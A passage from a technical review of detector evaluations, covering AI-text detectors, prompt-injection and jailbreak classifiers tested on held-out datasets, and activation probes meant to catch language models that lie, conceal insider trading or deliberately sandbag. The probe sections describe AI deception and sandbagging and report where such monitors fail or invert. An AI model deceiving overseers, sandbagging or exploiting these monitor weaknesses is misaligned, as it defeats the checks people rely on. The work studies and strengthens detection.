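The score divides a text's average surprise, or negative log-probability, by the cross-entropy, which measures the average surprise one model would assign to the other's predictions. If the cross-entropy is 2.5, a text with an average surprise of 2.0 scores 0.8 and one with 2.8 scores 1.12. Low scores suggest AI text. The division adjusts for subjects on which any continuation would be surprising.

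Binoculars originally used Falcon-7B as the observer and Falcon-7B-Instruct as the performer. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) uses the performer to measure the text's surprise, which is the numerator of the score. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the numerator as coming from the observer. Implementations based on these two descriptions would give different scores for the same text.

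### Binoculars in five tests

The most recent of the five tests is in *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | AI-written texts | Result for Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o's reviews of papers submitted to an AI conference | AUROC 0.965 |
| Li and colleagues | Encyclopedia passages, news and stories by three open models | TPR 92.0% at 5% FPR |
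| Ebrahimi and colleagues | A sample of RAID, a benchmark with 11 generators and deliberately altered texts | AUROC 0.739 |
| Creo and Ranganath | A mixture from ten public datasets and 15 domains | AUROC 0.616, TPR 1.4% at 1% FPR |
| Zhao and colleagues | Abstracts, stories, news and customer reviews by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B | AUROC 0.590 |

A TPR of 92% at a 5% FPR guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.87, because the ROC curve can't fall after that point. The results in the second and last rows therefore differ widely, although both studies use news articles from the XSum dataset and stories from WritingPrompts, and both gave the generator roughly the first 30 words or tokens of a human text to continue. On these two domains, Zhao and colleagues report AUROCs of only 0.531 and 0.667. Text length probably doesn't explain the difference, because Li and colleagues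 aimed for continuations of 220 tokens and about two-thirds of the texts in Zhao and colleagues' study are longer than 150 words.

The remaining differences are in the generators and the scoring models. Li and colleagues used the Falcon pair to score text from Granite, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models. Zhao and colleagues tested text from newer chat models and name GPT-Neo-2.7B, a much older model, as their scorer for white-box detectors. Binoculars needs two models, so this doesn't fully specify their version. The newer generators and the older scorer could each lower the AUROC, but comparing the two studies can't show how much each contributes.

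Binoculars' AUROC of 0.616 is harder to explain, because Fast-DetectGPT has an AUROC of 0.861 on the same texts. The two detectors are within 0.05 of each other in the RAID test and in the October 2026 benchmark, so the gap of 0.245 may reflect how the researchers ran Binoculars as well as which texts they used. An independent rerun on the same 5,000 texts would help separate these causes.

### The same threshold, different generators

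The peer-review study by Yu and colleagues isolates the generator better. They had five language models review papers that people had already reviewed for two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. They set the Binoculars threshold to flag 0.1% of a sample of human ICLR reviews. Across all their ICLR reviews, it then caught 98.9% of those written by Llama 3.1 70B but 23.4% of those by GPT-4o. The realised FPR was 0.8%, so even the lower figure benefits from a looser threshold than intended. In the main test, which used only papers from before ChatGPT's release, the realised rates were closer to the targets:

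| Generator | Caught at 0.1% target (0.2% realised) | Caught at 1% target (1.0% realised) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.5% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o | 17.1% | 45.2% |

AUROC depends on how AI texts rank against human texts, so a new generator can change it even when the detector and the human texts stay the same. Suppose four human texts score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two texts from an old model score 5 and 6. The AUROC is 1. If two texts from a new model score 2.5 and 3.5, they outrank two and three of the human texts, respectively, and the AUROC is 0.625. A benchmark with both models' texts would give 0.81, the average of the two AUROCs weighted by each model's share of the AI texts.

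The Fast-DetectGPT result from Creo and Ranganath looks like such a mixture. Under the normal model used earlier, an AUROC of 0.861 corresponds to a TPR of about 21% at a 1% FPR, but the measured TPR is 59.0%. Those 59% of AI texts score above nearly all the human texts, so the other 41% must have an AUROC of only about 0.67 for the overall AUROC to be 0.861.

### What the generator was asked to do

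The instructions to the generator can matter more than its identity. Ebrahimi and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT on XSum articles that models had rewritten, polished, expanded or generated:

| AUROC | Rewrite | Polish | Expand | Generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.268 | 0.731 | 0.780 | 0.991 |
| GPT-4o | 0.397 | 0.601 | 0.635 | 0.890 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.691 | 0.819 | 0.934 | 0.983 |

The top right AUROC is close to the original paper's 0.9887, so this implementation evidently works. The top left AUROC is well below 0.5, which means the detector usually scores ChatGPT's rewritten articles as more human than the originals. Reversing the scores would raise that AUROC to 0.732 but lower the one for generated articles to 0.009.

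It is also unclear whether human text rewritten by AI should count as a positive. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o edit human reviews, Binoculars at its 0.1% threshold flagged 0.6% of the lightly edited ones and 9.2% of the most heavily edited. A conference that allows AI help with wording would count most of the unflagged reviews as correct passes, while one that forbids all AI use would count them as misses.

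### Length

Longer texts should be easier to classify because averaging over more tokens reduces noise. If tokens contributed independently, four times as many would halve the noise and double the gap between the classes, measured in standard deviations. Under the normal model, a gap of 1 would become 2, and the AUROC would rise from 0.76 to 0.92. Li and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model of text, the error rate of suitable tests shrinks exponentially with length as long as editing stays below a certain limit.

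Tokens in real text are not independent, and other differences can matter more than length. Zhao and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how hard each text is to classify and how well each text separates good detectors from bad ones. Domain was more strongly associated with these properties than length was.

### Rankings by domain, generator and metric

In that October 2026 benchmark, DetectGPT has the highest overall AUROC of 14 detectors, at 0.742. Its rank varies widely by domain, as do those of Binoculars and LogRank, a simpler method that averages the logarithm of each token's rank among the model's predictions:

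| AUROC (rank of 14) | ArXiv abstracts | Stories | Customer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.722 (8th) | 0.797 (1st) | 0.583 (3rd) |
| LogRank | 0.809 (4th) | 0.557 (7th) | 0.552 (6th) |
| Binoculars | 0.661 (11th) | 0.667 (3rd) | 0.523 (8th) |

DetectGPT's overall lead is also less certain than it looks. Its accuracy is 0.625, so with equal numbers of human and AI texts, its TPR exceeds its FPR by 0.25. Zhao and colleagues say they chose the threshold that maximizes this difference. If so, the ROC curve never rises more than 0.25 above the diagonal, and the area under it is at most 0.72. The reported AUROC is higher than that, so it and the accuracy can't both come from this procedure.

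LogRank has the highest F1 of the 14 detectors, at 0.703, and DetectGPT has the lowest, at 0.626. This ranking means little, because labeling every text AI-written would give an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than seven of the detectors achieve.

Changing the generator can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. In the peer-review study, with thresholds set for a 1% FPR, Fast-DetectGPT catches 80.6% of Llama's reviews and DetectGPT catches 19.7%. On Claude's reviews, DetectGPT catches 11.1% and Fast-DetectGPT less than 1%. Changing the metric reverses a ranking in the test by Creo and Ranganath. A trained classifier called MAGE has a higher AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT (0.913 against 0.861), but at a 1% FPR it catches only 4.2% of AI texts, while Fast-DetectGPT catches 59.0%. On this evidence, a university that needs to avoid false accusations should prefer Fast-DetectGPT.

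Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, make the usual objection that AUROC includes the high-FPR region, and add that real users must fix a threshold in advance. They propose a weighted AUROC in which the weight halves with every five points of FPR, and multiply it by a stability score based on how much the FPR varies between domains or generators. The weighting suits real use, but the stability score doesn't test a fixed threshold, because it takes each FPR at the best threshold for that setting. If all the scores in one domain were shifted upwards, the best threshold would shift with them and the FPR there would stay the same. The detector would look just as stable, even if no single threshold worked in both domains.

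### Reruns of published results

*DetectZoo*'s abstract says that each detector "reproduces the original published results". For text, however, Ebrahimi and colleagues compare their reruns with tables in four later papers, not with the original papers on DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. The gaps vary widely:

| Detector and test | Published AUROC | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR (a trained classifier), RAID | 0.829 | 0.826 |
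| Fast-DetectGPT, ChatGPT texts in three domains | 0.962 | 0.922 |
| Log-likelihood, rewritten news | 0.434 | 0.496 |
| Entropy, rewritten news | 0.586 | 0.493 |
| GECScore (based on grammar corrections), news | 0.892 | 0.454 |

The Fast-DetectGPT gap is 0.040, not 0.030 as stated in the text. The printed averages for rewritten news also leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4o, two of the six generators in the table. Including them lowers Fast-DetectGPT's average from 0.51 to 0.45.

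GECScore is the clearest failure to reproduce. Ebrahimi and colleagues report using the original configuration on the same benchmark, yet their result is worse than chance. Either the two implementations differ in a way not specified in the configuration, or one of the results is wrong. They also reran another detector, Text Fluoroscopy, but its trained classifier wasn't available and they substituted a simpler score, so the rerun is not a fair test of the original.

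Ayoobi and colleagues also attribute a mismatch on RAID to missing fine-tuning. The AUPRCs in their rerun all exceed 0.95, whereas the published ones range from 0.557 to 0.997. But AI texts make up about 97% of RAID by their counts, so even random scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.97. One detector in the rerun has an AUPRC of 0.954 and an AUROC of 0.423.

Most of the larger differences between studies are not failures of this kind. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROCs of 0.268 on rewritten articles and 0.991 on generated ones can both be correct, and neither refutes the original 0.9887. But they are evidence against any claim that the detector recognises AI writing in general. The October 2026 benchmark is closer than the original paper to the task of checking essays that students may have written with GPT-5, but its AUROC of 0.600 for Fast-DetectGPT depends on the benchmark's scoring model as well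 as its texts.

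## Prompt-attack classifiers tested on a dataset left out of training

Developers often train and test prompt-attack classifiers on the same collection of public datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested such classifiers on datasets left out of their training. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 on the left-out datasets.

The benchmark contains 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a model reads for a user, such as an email. Fomin takes the model's activations at the last token of each user message and trains a logistic regression on them.

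### Two ways of holding out prompts

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts and divides them into five parts. A classifier trains on four parts and scores the fifth, and this repeats until every part has been scored. No classifier scores a prompt it trained on, but each part contains prompts from every dataset, so the classifier has usually trained on many other prompts from the same dataset.

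Leave-one-dataset-out divides the prompts by source instead. The classifier trains on all datasets but one and scores the one left out, and the procedure repeats for each dataset. Fomin merges two password datasets, which leaves 17 rounds. The AUROC fell on all four models:

| Model | Cross-validation | Datasets left out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
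| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUROCs in the last row actually imply a gap of 16.9 points.

A separate test set doesn't reveal the problem if it comes from the same sources. Six of the datasets have official test splits, on which the Llama probe's AUROC was 0.997. Its accuracy on each one was usually much lower when the whole dataset was left out:

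| Dataset | Official test split | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (all password attacks) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (all harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples of prompts, but this difference is unlikely to explain drops of 17 to 25 points. The results also depend on the model. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools, the probe detected 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

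### How much the source gives away

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so knowing that a prompt comes from one of these 11 is enough to label it. The published dataset sizes imply that a classifier that could only recognise a prompt's source, and scored the prompt by the share of attacks in that dataset, would have an AUROC of 0.97 in cross-validation. It would have no basis for scoring prompts from a new dataset.

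This is the same effect as the task rule on RAGTruth, but it is stronger here because only about 2% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC have both prompts from the same dataset. A cross-validation score of 0.996 is therefore weak evidence that the probe can distinguish an attack from a harmless prompt of the same type.

Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time with the same activations and 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much larger set of features, few of them active at once. Random guessing among 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. The activations therefore contain information about a prompt's dataset, though this doesn't prove that the attack classifier uses it.

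When Enron is left out of training, the probe flags 17% of its harmless emails. This may be because the emails left in the training data are usually attacks. Two other datasets, BIPIA and LLMail, contain many emails with planted attacks and almost no harmless ones.

Fomin also measured the gap on mixed datasets, to check that single-class datasets don't account for all of it. Across five mixed datasets, the gap averaged 12.5 points and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2, but Fomin doesn't name the metric. Adding BIPIA, which is 95% attacks, raises the average to 41.1. That implies a drop of about 91 points on BIPIA, yet the probe is 63.1% accurate on it in the main results, so the drop there can't exceed 37. The check on mixed datasets must have used a different classifier or different settings. The four mixed datasets in the table above are better evidence, and two of them show large drops.

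Those drops in accuracy may not mean that the probe ranks prompts badly, because accuracy also depends on the threshold. The threshold here was 0.5, but Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

### Coefficient retention

Fomin also looked for individual features that depend on one dataset, using the sparse autoencoder's features because they are easier to interpret than raw activations. Let w_j be the coefficient of feature j in a classifier trained on everything, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its coefficient when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

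r_j = minimum over i of w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j.

If a coefficient is 4.0 with all the data, stays above 3.6 in most rounds and drops to 0.4 without Mosscap, its retention is 0.1. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 are shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). On Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

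Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts are active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts, so they would look useful to anyone who checked only that ratio. One of the six kept just 3% of its coefficient when Jayavibhav was left out of training.

Low retention shows that a feature's weight depends on one dataset, but not why. A genuine sign of a rare attack would also lose its weight if only one dataset contained that attack, and a regression can shift weight between features that carry the same information. When Fomin deleted the 14 shortcuts, the average AUROC over the mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

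### Pooling scores from different classifiers

The AUROC of 0.912 has a technical weakness because Fomin pools the scores of all left-out prompts, although each dataset's scores come from a different classifier. In about 98% of the pairs of attack and benign prompts, the two scores therefore come from different classifiers, which may not share a scale.

*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues, 2018) describes many classifiers' scores as the sum of a part that depends on the item and a constant that depends on the training data. As in the RAGTruth example, adding a constant to one group's scores doesn't change that group's AUROC, but it can change the AUROC of the pooled scores.

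Leaving out a dataset can by itself shift the scores a classifier gives that dataset. Without Mosscap, the share of attacks in Fomin's training data falls from 47% to 41%. Without Dolly, a dataset of harmless prompts, it rises to 52%. If each classifier learned only this share, the one trained without Mosscap would score every Mosscap attack 0.41, and the one trained without Dolly would score every Dolly prompt 0.52. Combining these scores would rank every harmless Dolly prompt above every Mosscap attack.

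Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) studied this bias when single items are left out, in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.23 on random data, where a fair score is 0.5. They fixed this by also removing one training item of the opposite class in each round. Fomin gives both classes equal total weight in training, which should counter this bias, but other offsets can remain.

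Averaging per-dataset AUROCs avoids comparing scores from different classifiers, but it also gives small datasets as much weight as large ones, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out. A bigger problem is that AUROC compares positive examples with negative ones, so it can't be calculated for the 11 of Fomin's 17 datasets that contain only one class. With sparse-autoencoder features, the pooled AUROC is 0.838 and the average over the datasets with both classes is 0.867. These figures cover different datasets and use slightly different settings, so score offsets between classifiers may explain only part of the difference.

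Montoya Perez and colleagues recommend leaving out one positive and one negative example together, so that the same classifier scores both. Leaving out one attack dataset and one harmless dataset together would work the same way here. Pairing Fomin's six attack datasets with the five harmless ones would take 30 more classifiers, which is practical because each logistic regression trains in minutes. Until someone does this, it's unclear how much of the 8.4-point gap comes from pooling.

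### Attacks against a shared harmless pool

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, October 2026) deals with the single-class problem by comparing each left-out dataset's attacks with one fixed pool of harmless prompts. This gives an AUROC for all nine of its datasets that contain attacks, though only four have harmless prompts of their own. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC ranges from 0.800 for Deepset to 0.983 for AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests.

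The shared pool doesn't remove the offsets, because the attacks and most of the harmless prompts still get their scores from different classifiers. David and Fomin therefore base their conclusions on changes in AUROC rather than on its absolute level.

The change they tested was to add a short instruction after the user's message and read the activations at its end. One version asks the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and another uses the meaningless labels A and B. A third, neutral version only asks the model to read the message carefully. The table gives the average change in points, compared with no added instruction:

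| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, malicious/benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| AUROC, A/B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| AUROC, neutral | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| TPR at 1% FPR, malicious/benign | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |
| TPR at 1% FPR, A/B | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |

The malicious/benign instruction raised AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama, the two sets of labels improved AUROC about equally, but at a 1% false-positive rate, one caught many more attacks than using no instruction, and the other caught fewer.

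These gains are useful, but the study didn't measure whether the instruction closes the gap with cross-validation. Even with the better instruction, the probe catches on average only about 50% of attacks on Llama, 42% on Gemma and 35% on Qwen at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Fixes that changed little

Fomin tried seven ways to make the probe depend less on its training datasets. Adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for using activations that reveal the dataset, raised average accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.4 points, but the results were unstable. Setting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma to zero raised it by 0.7 points. Three ways of reweighting the training prompts lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points, and balancing the classes made almost no difference. None of these changes is large, though they are in accuracy and so aren't strictly comparable with the 8.4-point gap,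 which is in AUROC.

In the seventh and most informative attempt, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, which lowered accuracy by 1.75 points overall. Removing 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02. Some of what identifies a dataset must therefore also help detect attacks. Removing the dataset-identifying directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

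### The probe beside released guard models

Fomin also compared the Llama probe, tested on left-out datasets, with Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and with Llama-3.1-8B prompted to act as a judge. The probe's threshold was set each time to match the other model's false-positive rate on harmless datasets. Each cell gives the share of attacks caught by the other model and then by the probe:

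| Compared with | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% / 45.8% | 48.5% / 20.4% | 37.3% / 20.5% | 100% / 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% / 63.9% | 28.9% / 55.6% | 27.4% / 60.4% | 15.2% / 54.1% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% / 67.0% | 60.0% / 62.7% | 7.1% / 64.9% | 31.8% / 63.4% |

Fomin writes in the summary that the probe outperforms all three on injections hidden in outside text. But in the table, Prompt Guard 2 catches nearly twice as many as the probe at Prompt Guard 2's own false-positive rate. The probe does far outperform the other two. It can also process InjecAgent's tool calls, a format that neither guard accepts.

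The probe never trained on the dataset it was tested on, but the guards may have trained on some of these prompts, so the comparison may favor the guards. Prompt Guard 2 could also have gotten its perfect score on password extraction by reacting only to the system message about guarding a password, because every prompt in that dataset begins with that message and none is harmless.

### New attacks or shortcuts?

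Leaving out a dataset may also remove the only examples of a kind of attack. The gap would then partly measure how hard new attacks are to detect, not just how far the probe relied on shortcuts. Fomin tested this by leaving out whole categories:

| Accuracy | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
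| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Training on other datasets in the same category helps a lot for harmful requests, but adds a point or less for jailbreaks and injections. If novelty were the main problem, it should help a lot there too. This is evidence that novelty isn't the main problem, but it isn't conclusive because the categories are broad. One of the two jailbreak datasets is multilingual and the other relies on role-play, so leaving out either may remove a kind of attack from the training data.

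New types of attack can cause a large drop in accuracy even within one dataset. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built a single synthetic dataset and trained a text classifier on it. Accuracy was 100% on a random split and 75.5% when three types of attack, including instructions hidden in encodings such as base64, were left out of training. In repeated runs, every attack the classifier missed belonged to one of those three types.

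Adding 24 examples of encoded and split-up attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test focused on those types. But the classifier had mostly learned to flag the format. On another set of encoded prompts, the share of harmless ones it flagged rose from 8% to 91%. Training on a new type of attack can therefore improve detection without teaching the classifier to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts in the same format.

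*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of a familiar attack from that of a familiar format. It tests released detectors that read only text. One of them, PIGuard, had trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 in product names returned by a simulated shop's software. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing attacks it hadn't. On BIPIA, where the attacks were new to PIGuard but the surrounding emails, tables and code resembled its training data, it caught 95.1%. In these tests, a familiar format mattered more than a familiar attack, although only nine of the InjecAgent attacks were new to PIGuard.

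*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of shortcuts. They trained each probe on one attack dataset and one harmless dataset, then had GPT-4o make the attacks harmless while keeping their grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the altered prompts. After GPT-4o also rephrased the altered prompts from two of the datasets, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. The test included no new kind of attack, so novelty can't explain the false alarms. The effect may be weaker in a probe trained on 17 datasets, where no single phrasing separates the classes as neatly.

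Both explanations are therefore partly right, but Fomin's results can't show how many of the 8.4 points each accounts for. A left-out dataset is still the better test for users, because real traffic may bring both new attacks and new formats. Developers need to know the cause to decide what data to collect. Adding more attacks to the training data will help the classifier handle new ones, but correcting a shortcut also requires harmless prompts in the same format as the attacks.

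## Deception probes moved to new kinds of deception

A deception probe reads a language model's activations and scores how likely the model is to be lying or otherwise misleading its user. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for such a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. On other kinds of deception, probes trained in the same way have had AUROCs as low as 0.12. At 0.12, a probe usually scores honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

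### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

Apollo's training data consist of short factual statements, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and contain no strategic lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes the procedure. Apollo's researchers insert each statement twice as the model's reply, once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a dishonest one. They record one layer's activations at every token of the reply except the last five, then train a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model received.

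Dropping the last five tokens keeps the probe from learning whether the statement is true. At "The blue whale is the", the model hasn't yet reached the word that makes the statement true or false, so the two versions differ only because of the instruction.

To score a new reply, the probe averages over its tokens:

score = average over tokens of (w · h) + b,

where h is the vector of activations at a token, w the learned weights and b a constant. Averaging the activations first and then scoring the result gives the same number. But training on averaged activations can produce different weights from training on single tokens, so "a linear probe averaged over the reply" describes more than one detector.

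The published AUROCs come from scenarios very different from the statements used to train the probe. In one, a model conceals insider trading, and in another it sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on a test. The original results were therefore already evidence that the probe transfers to some new kinds of deception.

### Thirty transfers on smaller models

In an August 2026 test, a researcher recomputed nine of Apollo's published AUROCs from the released scores and matched all nine exactly. The researcher then fed the released transcripts, which the 70B model had written, to five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each model got three probes, one trained on role-play scenarios, one on insider trading and one on sandbagging, and each probe was tested on all three datasets.

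The results form a transfer matrix that pairs each training dataset with each test dataset. When the two were the same, the mean AUROC on held-out examples was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. When they differed, the mean AUROC was 0.468 across 30 transfers, six per model.

The transfers varied, although a mean AUROC so close to 0.5 suggests guessing. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on the five models, averaging 0.21, so the other 25 transfers must have averaged 0.52. Only 11 of the 30 transfers had AUROCs below 0.5.

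### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

An AUROC of 0.157 means a random deceptive reply outscores a random honest one only 15.7% of the time. The standard errors were at most 0.016, so this isn't due to chance. The probe separates the two classes quite well, but in the wrong direction. This can happen when a cue reverses between datasets. For example, if deceptive replies are longer than honest ones in the training data but shorter in the test data, a probe that relies on length will rank the test replies backwards.

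Reversing the scores, as in the example of the rewritten news articles, would turn the AUROC of 0.157 into 0.843. Detecting that the scores are backwards requires labelled sandbagging replies, though ten honest and ten deceptive ones would usually be enough for an AUROC this far from 0.5. The correction would apply only to sandbagging. On held-out role-play, the same reversal would lower the 8B Llama model's AUROC from 0.937 to 0.063. If a model both lies in role-play and sandbags, neither the original scores nor the reversed ones work for everything it writes.

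### The same transfer with other settings

None of this refutes Apollo's figures for the 70B model. The models in the August test were much smaller and were given lies written by another model, and the probes were trained on role-play and other scenarios instead of instruction pairs. The test also included reasoning in its averaged scores, while Apollo's released configurations exclude it.

Even on the small models, the inversion depends on which tokens the probe averages over. A follow-up post by the same researcher, *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different*, compared two probes on Llama-3.2-3B, both trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging. The probe that averaged over the whole reply had an AUROC of 0.221, and the one that averaged over the last four tokens had an AUROC of 0.577. Replacing every reply with one fixed sentence that contained only the chosen answer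 raised the first AUROC by 0.207 and lowered the second by 0.192. Reproducing the score therefore requires knowing which tokens were used, as well as the layer and the type of probe.

A second team got a different result with the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the same source of data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Apollo's role-play scenarios and tested it on sandbagging. Its AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the August test. The probes used different layers (15 in one study and about 9 in the other, out of 32). The studies also separated honest from deceptive replies differently, with 246 sandbagging replies counted as deceptive in one and 420 in the other. The two results alone can't show which difference matters more.

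### Information that the probe doesn't use

A probe can fail to transfer because the model's activations don't contain the relevant information, or because the probe learned to read the wrong part of them. Yoo and Skapars tried to tell these apart. They found the 100 directions along which the activations vary most in the role-play data, called principal components, and trained probes on all or some of them:

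| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on the test dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The 100 components contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies in both datasets. With about 14 well-chosen components, even a probe that learned its weights from role-play transfers well. Yoo and Skapars conclude that the original probe learned a direction that doesn't transfer. Natarajan and colleagues report something similar for Gemma 2 9B, where probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets.

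These probes may not be detecting deception, though. In Apollo's sandbagging data, nearly all the deceptive replies answer questions from one source, and nearly all the honest ones answer questions from another. According to *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different*, a score based only on the source has an AUROC of 0.946. A probe trained on this dataset can learn the source instead of deception, the same kind of shortcut the prompt-attack probes could take. In the August test, such probes scored 0.99 or more even on a model with 1 billion parameters.

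Choosing components doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because the search used sandbagging labels and may have picked components that happen to track the source of the question. The language model's choice is less exposed to this problem because it used no test data. The model selected components that seemed to describe a general deceptive strategy, and these closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging.

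### New lies on the 70B model

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer on Llama-3.3-70B itself. Five of its six datasets came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies that the tested models wrote, and the sixth consisted of Apollo-style instruction pairs. Probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the other five. Transfer was clearly better than in the August test, but 6 of the 30 transfers were still inverted, with scores below 0.5.

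They also trained a probe on the instruction pairs alone, at layer 40 of 80. The creators of Liars' Bench had already published results for a probe trained in the same way at layer 20:

| AUROC by type of lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading someone in a game | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denying knowledge of hazardous topics | 0.12 | 0.94 |
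| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Lying on instruction | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The layer-20 probe tends to score honest responses above deceptive ones on the denials-of-knowledge dataset, and the layer-40 probe makes the same error on the insider-trading dataset. A developer who chose the layer using either dataset would pick the one that fails on the other. The layer-40 probe scores 0.971 on a separate set of 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers from the UK AI Security Institute, so its reported performance could be excellent or worse than chance, depending on the test set.

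Most of the probe's original 0.94 AUROC for denials of knowledge probably reflects the wording of the replies. In this dataset, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing an answer, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies do. A rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without any access to the model. Al Zami and colleagues therefore tested the probe on the 190 replies that consist of exactly the sentence "I do not know the answer." On these, its AUROC falls to 0.779, and 2.5% of random directions in the activations score above 0.733.

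The probe also flags none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which allows 1% false positives on replies to ordinary instructions. The jailbreak detectors' thresholds also failed to carry over to new text.

### What the training instruction teaches

Natarajan and colleagues find that the choice of instruction matters most. With Apollo's default instruction pair on Gemma 2 9B, AUROC ranges from 0.374 to 0.984 over ten datasets and averages 0.689. The lowest value comes from questions in MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe. That value is about three standard errors below 0.5, so it probably isn't due to chance.

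They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, factual statements, layers and token selections. The instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 0.6% for the token selection. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction explained 71.0%.

The small shares of variance for layer and tokens are hard to reconcile with the reversals above. But these shares depend on how widely each factor varies, and the three layers tested on Gemma (20, 25 and 31) are fairly close together. The study also measured variance on examples from only three datasets, none of which includes sandbagging or insider trading. Its results support choosing the instruction carefully, but they don't justify ignoring the other settings.

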